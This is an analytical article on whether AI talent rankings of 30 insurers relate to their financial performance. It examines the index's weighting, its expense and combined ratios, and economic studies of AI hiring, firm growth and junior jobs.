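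| Leadership | 15% | What the company and its executives say about AI, and the outcomes they report |
| Transparency | 10% | Staff, processes and publications for responsible AI |

With these weights, a high talent score can outweigh low scores on the other three pillars. If one insurer scores 80 out of 100 for talent and 40 on each of the others, its total is 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 40 = 58. A second insurer that scores 40 for talent and 60 on each of the others gets 51, so it ranks lower.

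Only part of the talent pillar's 45% depends on the number of AI specialists, because one of the pillar's two parts covers training and hiring schemes. But specialists in responsible AI also count towards transparency, so a larger AI team may earn points in both pillars.

The weights can make it hard to tell why an insurer's rank changed. Insurance Journal attributed Chubb's rise from 19th to 12th overall mainly to its jump to third place for talent. Chubb also climbed from last place to 17th on innovation, which makes up 30% of the score and may have mattered just as much.

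### Why talent correlates with rank

Computer Weekly based its "correlates with success" headline on Allianz having more AI specialists than AXA, but a comparison of two companies cannot establish a correlation across 30. Allianz also had the largest AI staff a year earlier, as Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported in 2025, but AXA ranked first that year.

The full 2026 table does show a strong correlation between talent and overall rank. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree: 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. To calculate it, take the difference between each insurer's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. Chubb, for example, is 12th overall and third for talent, so it contributes 9², or 81. The total for all 30 insurers is 712, which gives:

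1 − (6 × 712) ÷ (30 × (30² − 1)) = 0.84

This number would be high even if AI staff had no connection with anything else in the index, because talent is part of the total. Suppose the four pillars were unrelated and their scores equally spread out. The correlation between talent and the total would then be talent's weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

0.45 ÷ √(0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.45 ÷ 0.57 = 0.79

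The fraction divides the amount that talent contributes to differences in the total by the spread of the total. The spread is calculated using squares because, when pillars are unrelated, high scores on one partly cancel low scores on another.

If Evident replaced its talent scores with random numbers with the same spread, those numbers would correlate with the total at about 0.79. The rank correlation would usually be slightly lower. With only 30 insurers, the difference between 0.79 and 0.84 could easily be due to chance.

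The other pillars make a useful comparison. The last three columns are calculations from Evident's published weights and ranks.

| Pillar | Weight | Correlation with total score if pillars were unrelated | Actual rank correlation with overall rank | Rank correlation with talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | 0.79 | 0.84 | – |
| Innovation | 30% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Leadership | 15% | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
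| Transparency | 10% | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Transparency correlates with overall rank almost as strongly as talent does. By Computer Weekly's reasoning, publishing policies on responsible AI also correlates with success. The transparency result is more informative than the talent result because a weight of 10% would by itself produce a correlation of only 0.18, so insurers that do well on transparency must also tend to do well on the other pillars.

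The last column avoids the circularity by comparing talent with the parts of the score that exclude it. These correlations are moderate. The weakest is 0.35, with innovation. Two unrelated rankings of 30 companies would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in 18. Combining the other three pillars' ranks by weight gives a correlation with talent of about 0.5.

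Insurers with strong AI talent tend to be more active in AI generally, with clear exceptions. Munich Re ranks second for innovation but 20th for talent, and USAA ranks fourth for talent but 26th for leadership. Company size could explain much of the pattern, since a large insurer can hire more engineers, file more patents and employ more people to write about responsible AI. These correlations are between one kind of AI activity and another, and none of them involves profits.

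### Evident's finding on expense ratios

In 2025, Evident compared its scores for the 22 listed insurers in the index with their expense ratios and found that higher scores correlated with declining ratios, according to Risk & Insurance. Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote in their newsletter that firms that lean into AI "have pushed that ratio down", which implies that AI caused the decline, although the finding is a correlation. Neither account includes the size of the correlation, the years compared or any adjustment for the type of insurer.

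With 22 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The sample also leaves out eight unlisted insurers, including USAA, which ranked first for talent that year.

The expense ratio can fall without any improvement in efficiency. An insurer that spends $28 for every $100 in premiums has an expense ratio of 28%. If it raises prices by 20% and its costs rise by 10%, it spends $30.80 for every $120, and the ratio drops to 25.7%. American insurers raised prices sharply in recent years, and those that raised them most would have seen their expense ratios fall whatever they did with AI.

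Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an insurer that has cut its costs has more money to spend on AI specialists. Or good managers may both control costs and invest in AI.

Size is another possible explanation. Large insurers spread the cost of a head office and computer systems over more premiums. They also tend to have more AI specialists, which can raise their talent score.

What insurers sell, and how they sell it, can affect their costs more than AI plausibly could. Commissions take more than 16% of premiums in commercial policies that cover several risks, but only 6% to 8% in private car insurance, according to Carrier Management (2026). An insurer that moved from an equal mix of the two to 60% car insurance would lower its expense ratio by almost a percentage point. McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* reports that property and casualty insurers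 with several sales channels have cost ratios at least 30% higher than those that sell only directly to customers, almost entirely because of selling costs.

Some testimony supports Evident's interpretation. Alan Schnitzer, chief executive of Travelers, said automation and AI had been "meaningful contributors" to his company's lower expense ratio over the past few years. He is in a good position to know, but most of that contribution may have come from ordinary automation rather than AI.

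According to Invezz, only 12 of the 30 insurers had disclosed any AI use with a tangible business outcome at the time. One might expect more to report savings if AI had already noticeably lowered expense ratios across the industry, although some may have saved money without disclosing it.

Evident's list of ten key findings for 2026 does not repeat the expense-ratio claim. In June of that year, Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote that more insurers would need to prove the following year that they could deliver "a boost to the bottom-line". Evident could now run a better test by checking whether insurers with high scores in 2025 later reduced their expense ratios more than similar insurers with low scores. This would at least measure the supposed cause before the effect.

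### What lowered American expense ratios

American property and casualty insurers' expense ratio fell from 27.7% in 2014 to 25.3% in 2024, according to AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurance. Carrier Management reported that 1.9 points of this 2.4-point fall came from "other acquisition expenses", meaning the costs of winning business apart from commissions. General expenses contributed the other 0.5 points, and commissions hardly changed.

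AM Best credited digitalisation, automation and advanced technology, but it also pointed to remote work, which reduced rent's share of these expenses. How much each contributed is unclear. Most of the decade had passed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI cannot explain much of the fall, though older machine learning may have helped.

Advertising cuts may also explain some of the falling expense ratios that Evident found, if its comparison included 2022 and 2023. Some car insurers cut their advertising in those years, when they were losing money, according to AM Best's *Best's Special Report*. Advertising expenses rose by 60% in 2024 as results recovered.

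The loss ratio fell by 5.4 points in 2024 alone, more than twice as much as the expense ratio fell over the whole decade. The combined ratio fell by only 5.1 points that year, so other costs rose slightly relative to premiums.

McKinsey's longer-term figures are less favourable, with the average property and casualty expense ratio staying between 27% and 32% since 2005. Technology raised labour productivity by 14% in property and casualty insurance and 24% in life, but insurers spent the gains on IT, compliance and running new digital tools alongside old systems. McKinsey's findings cover the global industry over two decades, so they are compatible with a modest decline in the US expense ratio since 2014.

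AI teams could repeat this pattern, because their salaries are an expense. A thousand specialists who cost $200,000 each would add 0.4 points to the expense ratio of an insurer with $50 billion in premiums. The ratio would improve only if they saved more than that.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AI to produce such savings, but later. In a January 2026 report that Carrier Management summarised, its analysts projected that AI would lower the expense ratio of the property and casualty insurers they follow from 30.5% to 28.5% in 2030. They calculated the savings in four steps:

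1. They used data from Anthropic to estimate which tasks AI agents could automate.
2. They matched those tasks to insurance jobs using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.
3. They used job postings to estimate how many people each insurer employs in each job.
4. They multiplied the share of each job that AI could automate by its salary.

An insurance sales agent, for example, earns about $82,000 a year. If AI can automate 21% of the job, the potential saving is about $17,000.

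The total for the insurers Morgan Stanley follows comes to $9.3 billion in 2030, which would raise their operating income by 11%. In 2026, however, operating income would be $2.4 billion lower with AI than without it. Morgan Stanley estimated potential savings of over $6 billion for that year, but assumed that only 10% would reach profits while the companies spent $3 billion on implementation.

If that timing is right, comparing AI scores with financial results in 2025 or 2026 is premature. The insurers investing most in AI could have worse results for a year or two even if their investment eventually pays off.

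Morgan Stanley's projection also gives little reason to expect the biggest gains at insurers with the most AI specialists. The calculation starts from the jobs AI could automate and does not use the number of specialists at each insurer. It projects a 9% increase in operating income for Chubb, which ranks third for talent, and an 8% increase for Progressive, which ranks 27th.

The projection assumes that insurers keep all the savings as profit by 2030, but competition may force them to cut prices instead. Claire-Marie Coste-Lepoutre, Allianz's chief financial officer, said in May 2026 that the company could use productivity gains to make its prices more attractive and grow. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays $65 in claims and spends $28 on expenses, and AI then saves it $2. If it lowers its price by $2, its combined ratio only falls from 93% to 92.9%. The lower price may win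 the insurer many new customers, but little of that benefit would show up in the combined ratio.

### Talent ranks and combined ratios in 2025

Some of AI's largest benefits may come from lower claims costs, which the expense ratio leaves out. The consultancy BCG found in *Soft rates and big risks reshape the US P&C market* that the best-performing American insurers earn higher returns mainly through better loss ratios. The combined ratio is therefore a fairer measure of underwriting success.

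For 2025, Chubb (2026) reported a combined ratio of 85.7% for its property and casualty business. Travelers reported 89.9%, according to Coverager's *Travelers reports fourth quarter and full year results*. The ratio was 85.2% for Allstate's property and liability business (Insurance Journal, February 2026) and 87.4% for Progressive (Insurance Journal, 2026, published a week earlier).

| Insurer | Talent rank, 2026 | Overall rank, 2026 | Combined ratio, 2025 |
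|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 3 | 12 | 85.7% |
| Travelers | 9 | 7 | 89.9% |
| Allstate | 15 | 9 | 85.2% |
| Progressive | 27 | 25 | 87.4% |

Among these four insurers, the rank correlation between AI talent and underwriting success is zero. Allstate had the best combined ratio but ranks third for talent. Progressive's combined ratio was 2.5 points better than Travelers', although Progressive ranks 18 places lower for talent.

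The 2026 ranks partly describe what insurers did after 2025, so the previous edition's ranks are arguably better to use. In that edition, Travelers was seventh for talent, Chubb eighth, Allstate 13th and Progressive 27th. With those ranks, the correlation becomes −0.4, so insurers with more AI talent tended to have slightly worse results.

Neither number shows that AI talent is useless. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the talent and profit rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. Adding a few more insurers would help only a little, because the combined ratio depends heavily on things other than AI talent.

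In 2024, Travelers had a better ratio than Allstate, at 92.5% compared with 94.3%. A year later, Allstate's ratio had improved by 9.1 points and was 4.7 points better than Travelers'. Both insurers had dropped two places in the AI talent ranking, Allstate from 13th to 15th, so their rankings do not explain why the order reversed.

The type of insurance each company sells is a better explanation. American property and casualty insurers had a combined ratio of just under 93% in 2025, the lowest in 19 years, according to S&P Global (2026). Private car and home insurance improved most, because of very large price increases and a fairly quiet year for natural disasters after the January wildfires. Allstate and Progressive mostly sell these kinds of insurance, while Chubb and Travelers do more business with companies.

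Catastrophe losses alone can far outweigh the effect of AI on an insurer's results. Allstate's catastrophe losses were about $5 billion in 2025, equal to almost nine points on its combined ratio, while Morgan Stanley expects AI to improve the expense ratio by two points by 2030. American insurers went from an underwriting loss of $22 billion in 2023 to a gain of about $63 billion in 2025. Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* attributed the strong 2025 result mainly to unusually low catastrophe losses.

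Lower catastrophe losses do not explain every good result. Chubb achieved its record combined ratio although its catastrophe losses were modestly higher than in 2024. Travelers also had higher catastrophe losses, which added 0.4 points to its ratio, but the ratio still improved by 2.6 points. Lower-than-expected costs on claims from earlier years lowered the ratio by 0.7 points, and better underlying results lowered it by 2.3. AI may have contributed to the better underlying results, along with price increases and the choice of customers.

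Talent rank is also an imperfect guide to how much an insurer uses AI. Progressive ranks 27th, yet the number of its customers getting repair estimates from photographs has risen by 82% a year on average since 2016. If some insurers' ranks don't reflect their use of AI, any real link between AI and profit becomes harder to detect.

The consultancy Capgemini claims that the 10% of property and casualty insurers with the most advanced AI are outperforming others on revenue growth and share price, according to Actuarial Post's *The moment of AI truth for property & casualty insurance*. But revenue growth can come from higher prices, and share prices reflect investors' hopes for AI as well as results so far. The insurers in Capgemini's leading group have put AI into wide use, but they could have done so with bought software and few specialists.

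### Whether the leaders' advantage is shrinking

Evident and Sellers disagree on whether the 2026 index shows other insurers catching up with Allianz and AXA. Evident wrote that the gap "is narrowing" as the capabilities that once set the two leaders apart spread, and that almost all 30 insurers improved their scores. Sellers wrote that the gap between the leaders and the middle of the ranking "is not narrowing. It is hardening."

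Evident is a better authority than Sellers, because Evident calculated the scores and Sellers was describing its research. Insurance Edge reported that the gap had "narrowed significantly". Allianz also described the gap as "narrowing rapidly", even though it has an incentive to emphasise its lead.

How much the gap narrowed is unknown because, as Insurance Journal noted, the 2026 report gives only ranks. In 2025 AXA scored 63 points and Allianz 61.5, while the other insurers averaged 35.5, almost 27 points below the two leaders' average. If the leaders stayed at 62 points and the third-place insurer rose from 45 to 55, the published ranks would be the same.

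The order of insurers is stable. The rank correlation between the two editions is 0.92, eight of the top ten in 2025 are still in the top ten, and the last four are in the same order. This order could fairly be described as "hardening", but insurers can get closer to the leaders without overtaking them.

Sellers also had some evidence for a lasting advantage. Only 8% of disclosed AI uses improve decisions across connected steps of a process, and nearly all of these belong to the top ten insurers. This shows that the leaders are ahead in the most advanced uses, but not that their lead is growing. Sellers also reported that Evident ends its study by asking whether the leaders' advantage will become "a structural separation" in the year ahead. At the start of his article, he had presented this possibility as Evident's verdict.

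Research output supports Evident's ranking. In the 2025 edition, AXA produced 24% of the 30 insurers' AI papers and received 42% of the citations. A year later, AXA's innovation rank had fallen from first to seventh. Twenty-four of the insurers now publish AI research, and the established group, mostly European companies, produces a declining share of it.

Some of the narrowing may come from how Evident awards points. If it gives credit for having an AI internship scheme, for example, insurers that started one this year gained points that the leaders already had. Using fewer indicators could also have changed the gap, unless Evident rescored 2025 by the new method.

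Insurers' costs could remain unequal even if the gap in their AI maturity narrowed. McKinsey argues that no insurer gains an advantage when all of them use the same models, but it expects AI to favour narrow specialists and insurers large enough to spread the investment over more premiums. Expense ratios already range from below 22% at the most efficient property and casualty insurers to 32% at the least efficient, and McKinsey says technology has widened that difference.

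## Economic studies of AI hiring and company performance

American companies that hired more AI specialists during the 2010s grew faster than similar companies, and there is fairly good evidence that the hiring contributed. Their costs rose about as fast as their sales, so they grew without becoming more efficient. Studies of generative AI have mostly measured jobs rather than profits. Several have found that companies adopting it employ relatively fewer junior staff.

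### How economists separate cause from correlation

Economists first measure each company's AI staff, usually from online résumés and job postings, to find out whether AI specialists cause growth or growing companies simply hire more of them. PwC's productivity comparison did not include this measurement.

Researchers then follow the same companies for several years and compare how much each one changed. If one insurer has always had a better-known brand than another, the brand raises its sales at both the start and the end of the period, so it has little effect on the change in sales.

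This does not account for changes during the study period. An insurer that launches a popular policy in 2014 will have higher sales and more money to hire engineers, even if the engineers contribute nothing. Economists therefore look for an instrument, which is something that led some companies to hire more AI specialists but was otherwise unrelated to their prospects.

Suppose a government held a lottery that made it easier for half of all insurers to recruit AI graduates. Over the next few years, the AI share of staff grows by 0.2 percentage points more at the winners than at the losers, and the winners' sales grow by 4% more. Since luck decided who won, the extra 0.2 points of AI staff appears to have raised sales by 4%. This conclusion holds only if the lottery affected sales through AI hiring alone. If the winners also received a tax cut, the estimated effect of AI hiring would include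 the effect of the tax cut.

### AI hiring and growth in the 2010s

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used a real-world substitute for random assignment. They followed 1,052 US-listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, using data from 535 million employment profiles worldwide and 180 million American job postings.

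To identify AI workers, the researchers calculated how often job postings that listed each of about 15,000 skills also mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision. The share was 90% for TensorFlow, a program for building AI models, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched people's job titles, job descriptions, patents and publications for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI. This method is much stricter than counting every posting that mentions an AI skill. By this measure, 0.29% of employees at listed companies worked in AI in 2018, up from 0.04% in 2007.

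Job postings were an imperfect guide to staff. In 2018, the rank correlation between a company's share of AI employees and its share of AI postings was 0.48. The results were similar with either measure, but the study relies mainly on résumés because they exclude unfilled vacancies and include staff who joined through acquisitions.

Companies that added more AI staff grew faster. An increase in the share of AI staff that was larger by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between companies) was associated with an additional 19.5% growth in sales over the eight years, or about two percentage points a year. The additional growth was 18.1% for employment and 22.3% for market value. AI hiring was very uneven, and the median company did not increase its AI share at all. The quarter of companies that increased it most grew their sales by 31% more than the rest.

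Several checks make it less likely that growth caused the hiring. Companies that hired AI staff had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years afterwards. AI hiring between 2010 and 2015 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2020. Larger companies and those with more cash hired more AI staff, which suggests that AI teams are partly a result of having money to spend. Babina and colleagues adjusted for company size and cash.

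They used companies' links to universities as their instrument. They identified the universities with the most AI researchers between 2005 and 2009, and calculated what share of each company's scientific and technical staff in 2010 had graduated from one of them. An insurer with 200 scientific and technical staff, 60 of them from these universities, would score 0.30. A rival with the same number of staff but ten of these graduates would score 0.05. Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same places, so when commercial demand for AI took off around 2012, the first insurer would have found it easier to hire AI graduates through links it had formed before it had much reason to want them.

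With this method and all the adjustments, the estimated effect on sales rose to 32%, with 33% for employment and 36% for market value. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for sales runs from about 2% to 61%. The result supports the conclusion that AI hiring raised sales, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Universities with strong AI research are strong in other ways, so companies linked to them might have grown for other reasons. Babina and colleagues adjusted for links to universities that excel in computer science generally and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also found that companies with links to the AI universities had not grown faster before 2010. Graduates of those universities may still have brought other new skills that became valuable in the same decade, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out.

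### Which companies gained, and how

The smallest third of companies gained nothing measurable from AI hiring. The table shows the extra growth over eight years associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share. It groups companies by their number of employees in 2010 relative to others in their sector.

| Size of company | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | +0.8% |
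| Middle third | +18.3% | +15.7% | +17.0% |
| Largest third | +20.4% | +18.2% | +24.2% |

Babina and colleagues suggest that large companies benefit more because they collect more data, which AI models need. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

The growth seems to have come from new products. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share was associated with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but process patents and sales per employee did not increase. Operating expenses and the cost of goods sold rose about as much as sales.

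If insurers behaved like the companies in this study, AI hiring would make them bigger without lowering their expense ratios, because their premiums and expenses would grow at the same rate. The finding Evident reported in 2025 would then need another explanation, although generative AI may save costs in ways that the AI of the 2010s did not.

The study also doesn't measure the return on an AI specialist's salary. Companies that launched new products must have spent money on much else besides AI staff.

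### Later studies of company performance

A company can also adopt AI by buying it. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) identified adopters by when they installed AI products. These companies later filed more patents than non-adopters, and other inventors cited their patents more often. Unlike in the earlier study, the effect was not concentrated among large companies, possibly because a small company can install a product without building its own team. Patents do not directly measure profits, but the result suggests that hiring specialists is not the only way to benefit from AI.

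Morse and Nain (2026) found that what they call AI-absorbing innovation increased employment, output and profits. They used AI developed in federal and university laboratories as their instrument. They attribute the growth to both better processes and new products, whereas Babina and colleagues found no sign of better processes. Profits rose along with revenue, and profit is closer than patent counts to what an insurer's shareholders mean by success. However, the study is about innovation that draws on AI, which is not the same as having more AI staff.

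Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that American companies that use AI more broadly also perform better. This is a correlation, so it may be that better-run companies adopt new tools in more departments. Only 2% of companies had cut jobs because of AI, while 66% used it to help people with their existing tasks. But companies that had put AI into particular business functions, or invested in it operationally, were more likely to have falling employment.

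### Generative AI and junior jobs

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), the best-known study of how generative AI affects junior staff, classifies a company as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", a specialist who builds generative AI into the company's work or runs it there. The figures below come from the paper's May 2026 revision.

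A search of 198.8 million American job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" found about 603,000 matches. A language model then classified about 132,000 of these as postings for integrators, meaning people who would install or run generative AI. That is fewer than a quarter of the matches, which is another reason to distrust counts based on keywords alone.

Of 281,111 companies in the sample, 10,433 had advertised at least one such job by March 2025. These companies were, on average, about five times as large as the others. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment in both groups from 2015.

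Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other companies until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change. The fall in junior jobs came mostly from slower hiring and was concentrated in occupations whose tasks generative AI can do.

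The timing makes it slightly harder to attribute the fall to AI adoption. The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 500 of the adopters had advertised for an integrator, judging by the rate the study gives for earlier months. The comparison counts a company as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to take over the work. But more than half of the adopters were in information or professional services, and many technology companies cut back in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

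Two further tests make that explanation less convincing. The first allowed junior and senior jobs in each industry to follow their own trends, and the fall remained. The second lined up companies by the quarter in which each first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, started falling about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years.

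Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, reached a more optimistic result with data from 41 countries. They inferred adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI, and compared foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. A parent company's decision to adopt AI probably has little to do with business conditions at, for example, its Brazilian subsidiary, which makes it easier to separate the effect of adoption from local conditions. However, a parent that is doing well may expand everywhere at once, so some of the difference between affiliates could have other causes.

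This study was the basis for Bloomberg's September story, *AI Adoption Is Driving Hiring, but Mostly for Senior Roles* (Kishan, 2026), which reported that over five years senior employment rose by 6.7% at adopting companies while junior employment fell by 3%. At those rates, a company with 100 junior and 250 senior employees would end up with 97 and about 267, a total increase of 4%. Its junior share would fall by 1.9 percentage points, the same drop that Kishan reports.

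The headline overstates the study's findings. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their evidence of overall job growth "suggestive" and describe the growth as modest. They are more confident that the mix of staff shifted towards senior people. They also found suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains.

Results from Denmark are less encouraging. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to find companies that first used AI in 2023, then tracked their employment through monthly payroll records. They estimated each company's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured later departures from it. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11% further behind its trend than employment at non-adopters had.

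All the decline came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Large adopters stayed on trend overall, although they shifted staff out of the occupations most exposed to AI. The economists do not claim that AI caused the decline, because the same strategy may lead a company both to adopt AI and to hire less. Two years is also a short period for estimating a trend, especially just after a pandemic.

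| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Employment at adopters, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Companies that advertised for a generative AI integrator | Junior jobs down about 9%; no break in the senior trend |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Companies whose job advertisements involve generative AI | Smaller junior share, mainly because senior jobs grew |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish companies that first reported using AI in 2023 | Down 11%, all at smaller companies |

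Studies of whole occupations also disagree about junior jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records up to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. Germany's ifo Institute reports a similar pattern in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026).

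*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet which found that postings for junior and senior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from their peak in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no reduction in total postings at companies or in industries that had adopted more AI, though the total could stay steady even if postings shifted from junior to senior jobs.

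A shift away from junior staff would be consistent with Evident's finding that more insurers now advertise AI internships and graduate jobs. An insurer could hire 20 AI graduates and leave 200 junior claims jobs unfilled in the same year.

### What managers report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Although 69% of the companies used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

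Executives may overlook small effects, so the survey is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. If AI raised a company's productivity by 1% over three years, its finance director could easily answer "no impact", because changes in prices and customers would be much larger.

AI has reduced workforces less often than survey respondents expected. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compared two of McKinsey's yearly surveys. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had done so, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The comparison is rough because different people may have answered each time. American insurers' hiring forecasts were similarly too high.

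In Bonin and colleagues' study of Danish companies, about half of those that had adopted AI said it had not yet been profitable.

### How far the findings apply to insurers

The link between AI hiring and growth probably extends to insurers to some degree. Babina and colleagues found it in finance as well as in manufacturing and retail. It was strong among large companies, and all 30 insurers in Evident's index are large. But the finance group also includes banks, so that result is not specific to insurers.

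Sales growth is a poor measure of success in insurance because an insurer can grow quickly by charging too little. For example, an insurer might charge $100 for a policy that costs $28 to sell and run and will eventually cost $80 in claims. It loses $8 on every policy, but its sales rise as soon as the low price attracts customers.

How soon an insurer knows its losses depends on the type of insurance. Most claims for damaged cars arrive and close within months. Claims against a company whose product injured people can take many years to settle, and until then the loss ratio depends on the insurer's estimate of what it will pay. If specialists hired in 2026 took two or three years to improve the pricing of such policies, the results might not be clear until well into the 2030s. The benefits of better claims handling for cars or homes could become clear much sooner.

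Growth from AI hiring in the 2010s came mainly through new products, and regulation could weaken that effect for insurers. Many American states have to approve certain policies and prices before an insurer can use them, so a new pricing model may not affect customers until long after it is ready. Insurers can use AI more freely in work that customers never see, such as sorting brokers' applications. This use is more likely to cut costs, but the study of the 2010s found no cost savings.

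Insurers also buy much of their AI. Babina and colleagues checked whether purchased AI affected their results by searching job descriptions for about a hundred outside AI products. Adding these to their measure did not change the results. But their data ended in 2018, before companies could buy general-purpose language models that read claims files. Specialists may matter less now because insurers can buy more of what specialists used to build, or each specialist may accomplish more with better tools. The study of installed AI products suggests that bought AI can help companies too, but it does not show which of these two effects is larger.

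Counts of AI specialists are also hard to compare. In the 2010s study, a rise of 0.35 percentage points in the AI share over eight years put a company at the 90th percentile. If Evident's 32% growth rate and its share of almost 2% are both right, insurers' AI share rose by about half a percentage point in one year. Evident almost certainly counts more kinds of job, so applying the 19.5% sales figure to its counts would be a mistake.

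The findings on junior jobs may be easier to apply to insurers, which employ many people in the kind of routine office work that generative AI can do. About 9% of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters, or roughly 900 companies, were in finance and insurance, but their main sample leaves out about 800 of the largest employers, probably including some of the American insurers in Evident's index. The results hold when they add these companies back, but the Danish study found no overall decline at large adopters.

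The link between AI staff and growth would be hard to test on insurers alone because there are so few large ones. The 19.5% sales estimate, based on 1,052 companies, had a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. If insurers varied as much as other companies do, the standard error for the 22 listed insurers that Evident compared would be about seven times as large, or 48 points, and a true effect of 20% would be impossible to tell from chance. Insurers are more alike than companies in general, which would reduce the error, but probably not enough.

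Effects would be easier to detect with more detailed data than annual company accounts. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual accounts, the confidence intervals ran from roughly −8% to +5%, too wide to reveal the decline they had found in monthly payrolls. For insurers, the equivalent of monthly payrolls would be records of individual policies and claims. Researchers could use these to compare similar policies that the same insurer priced with and without a new model.
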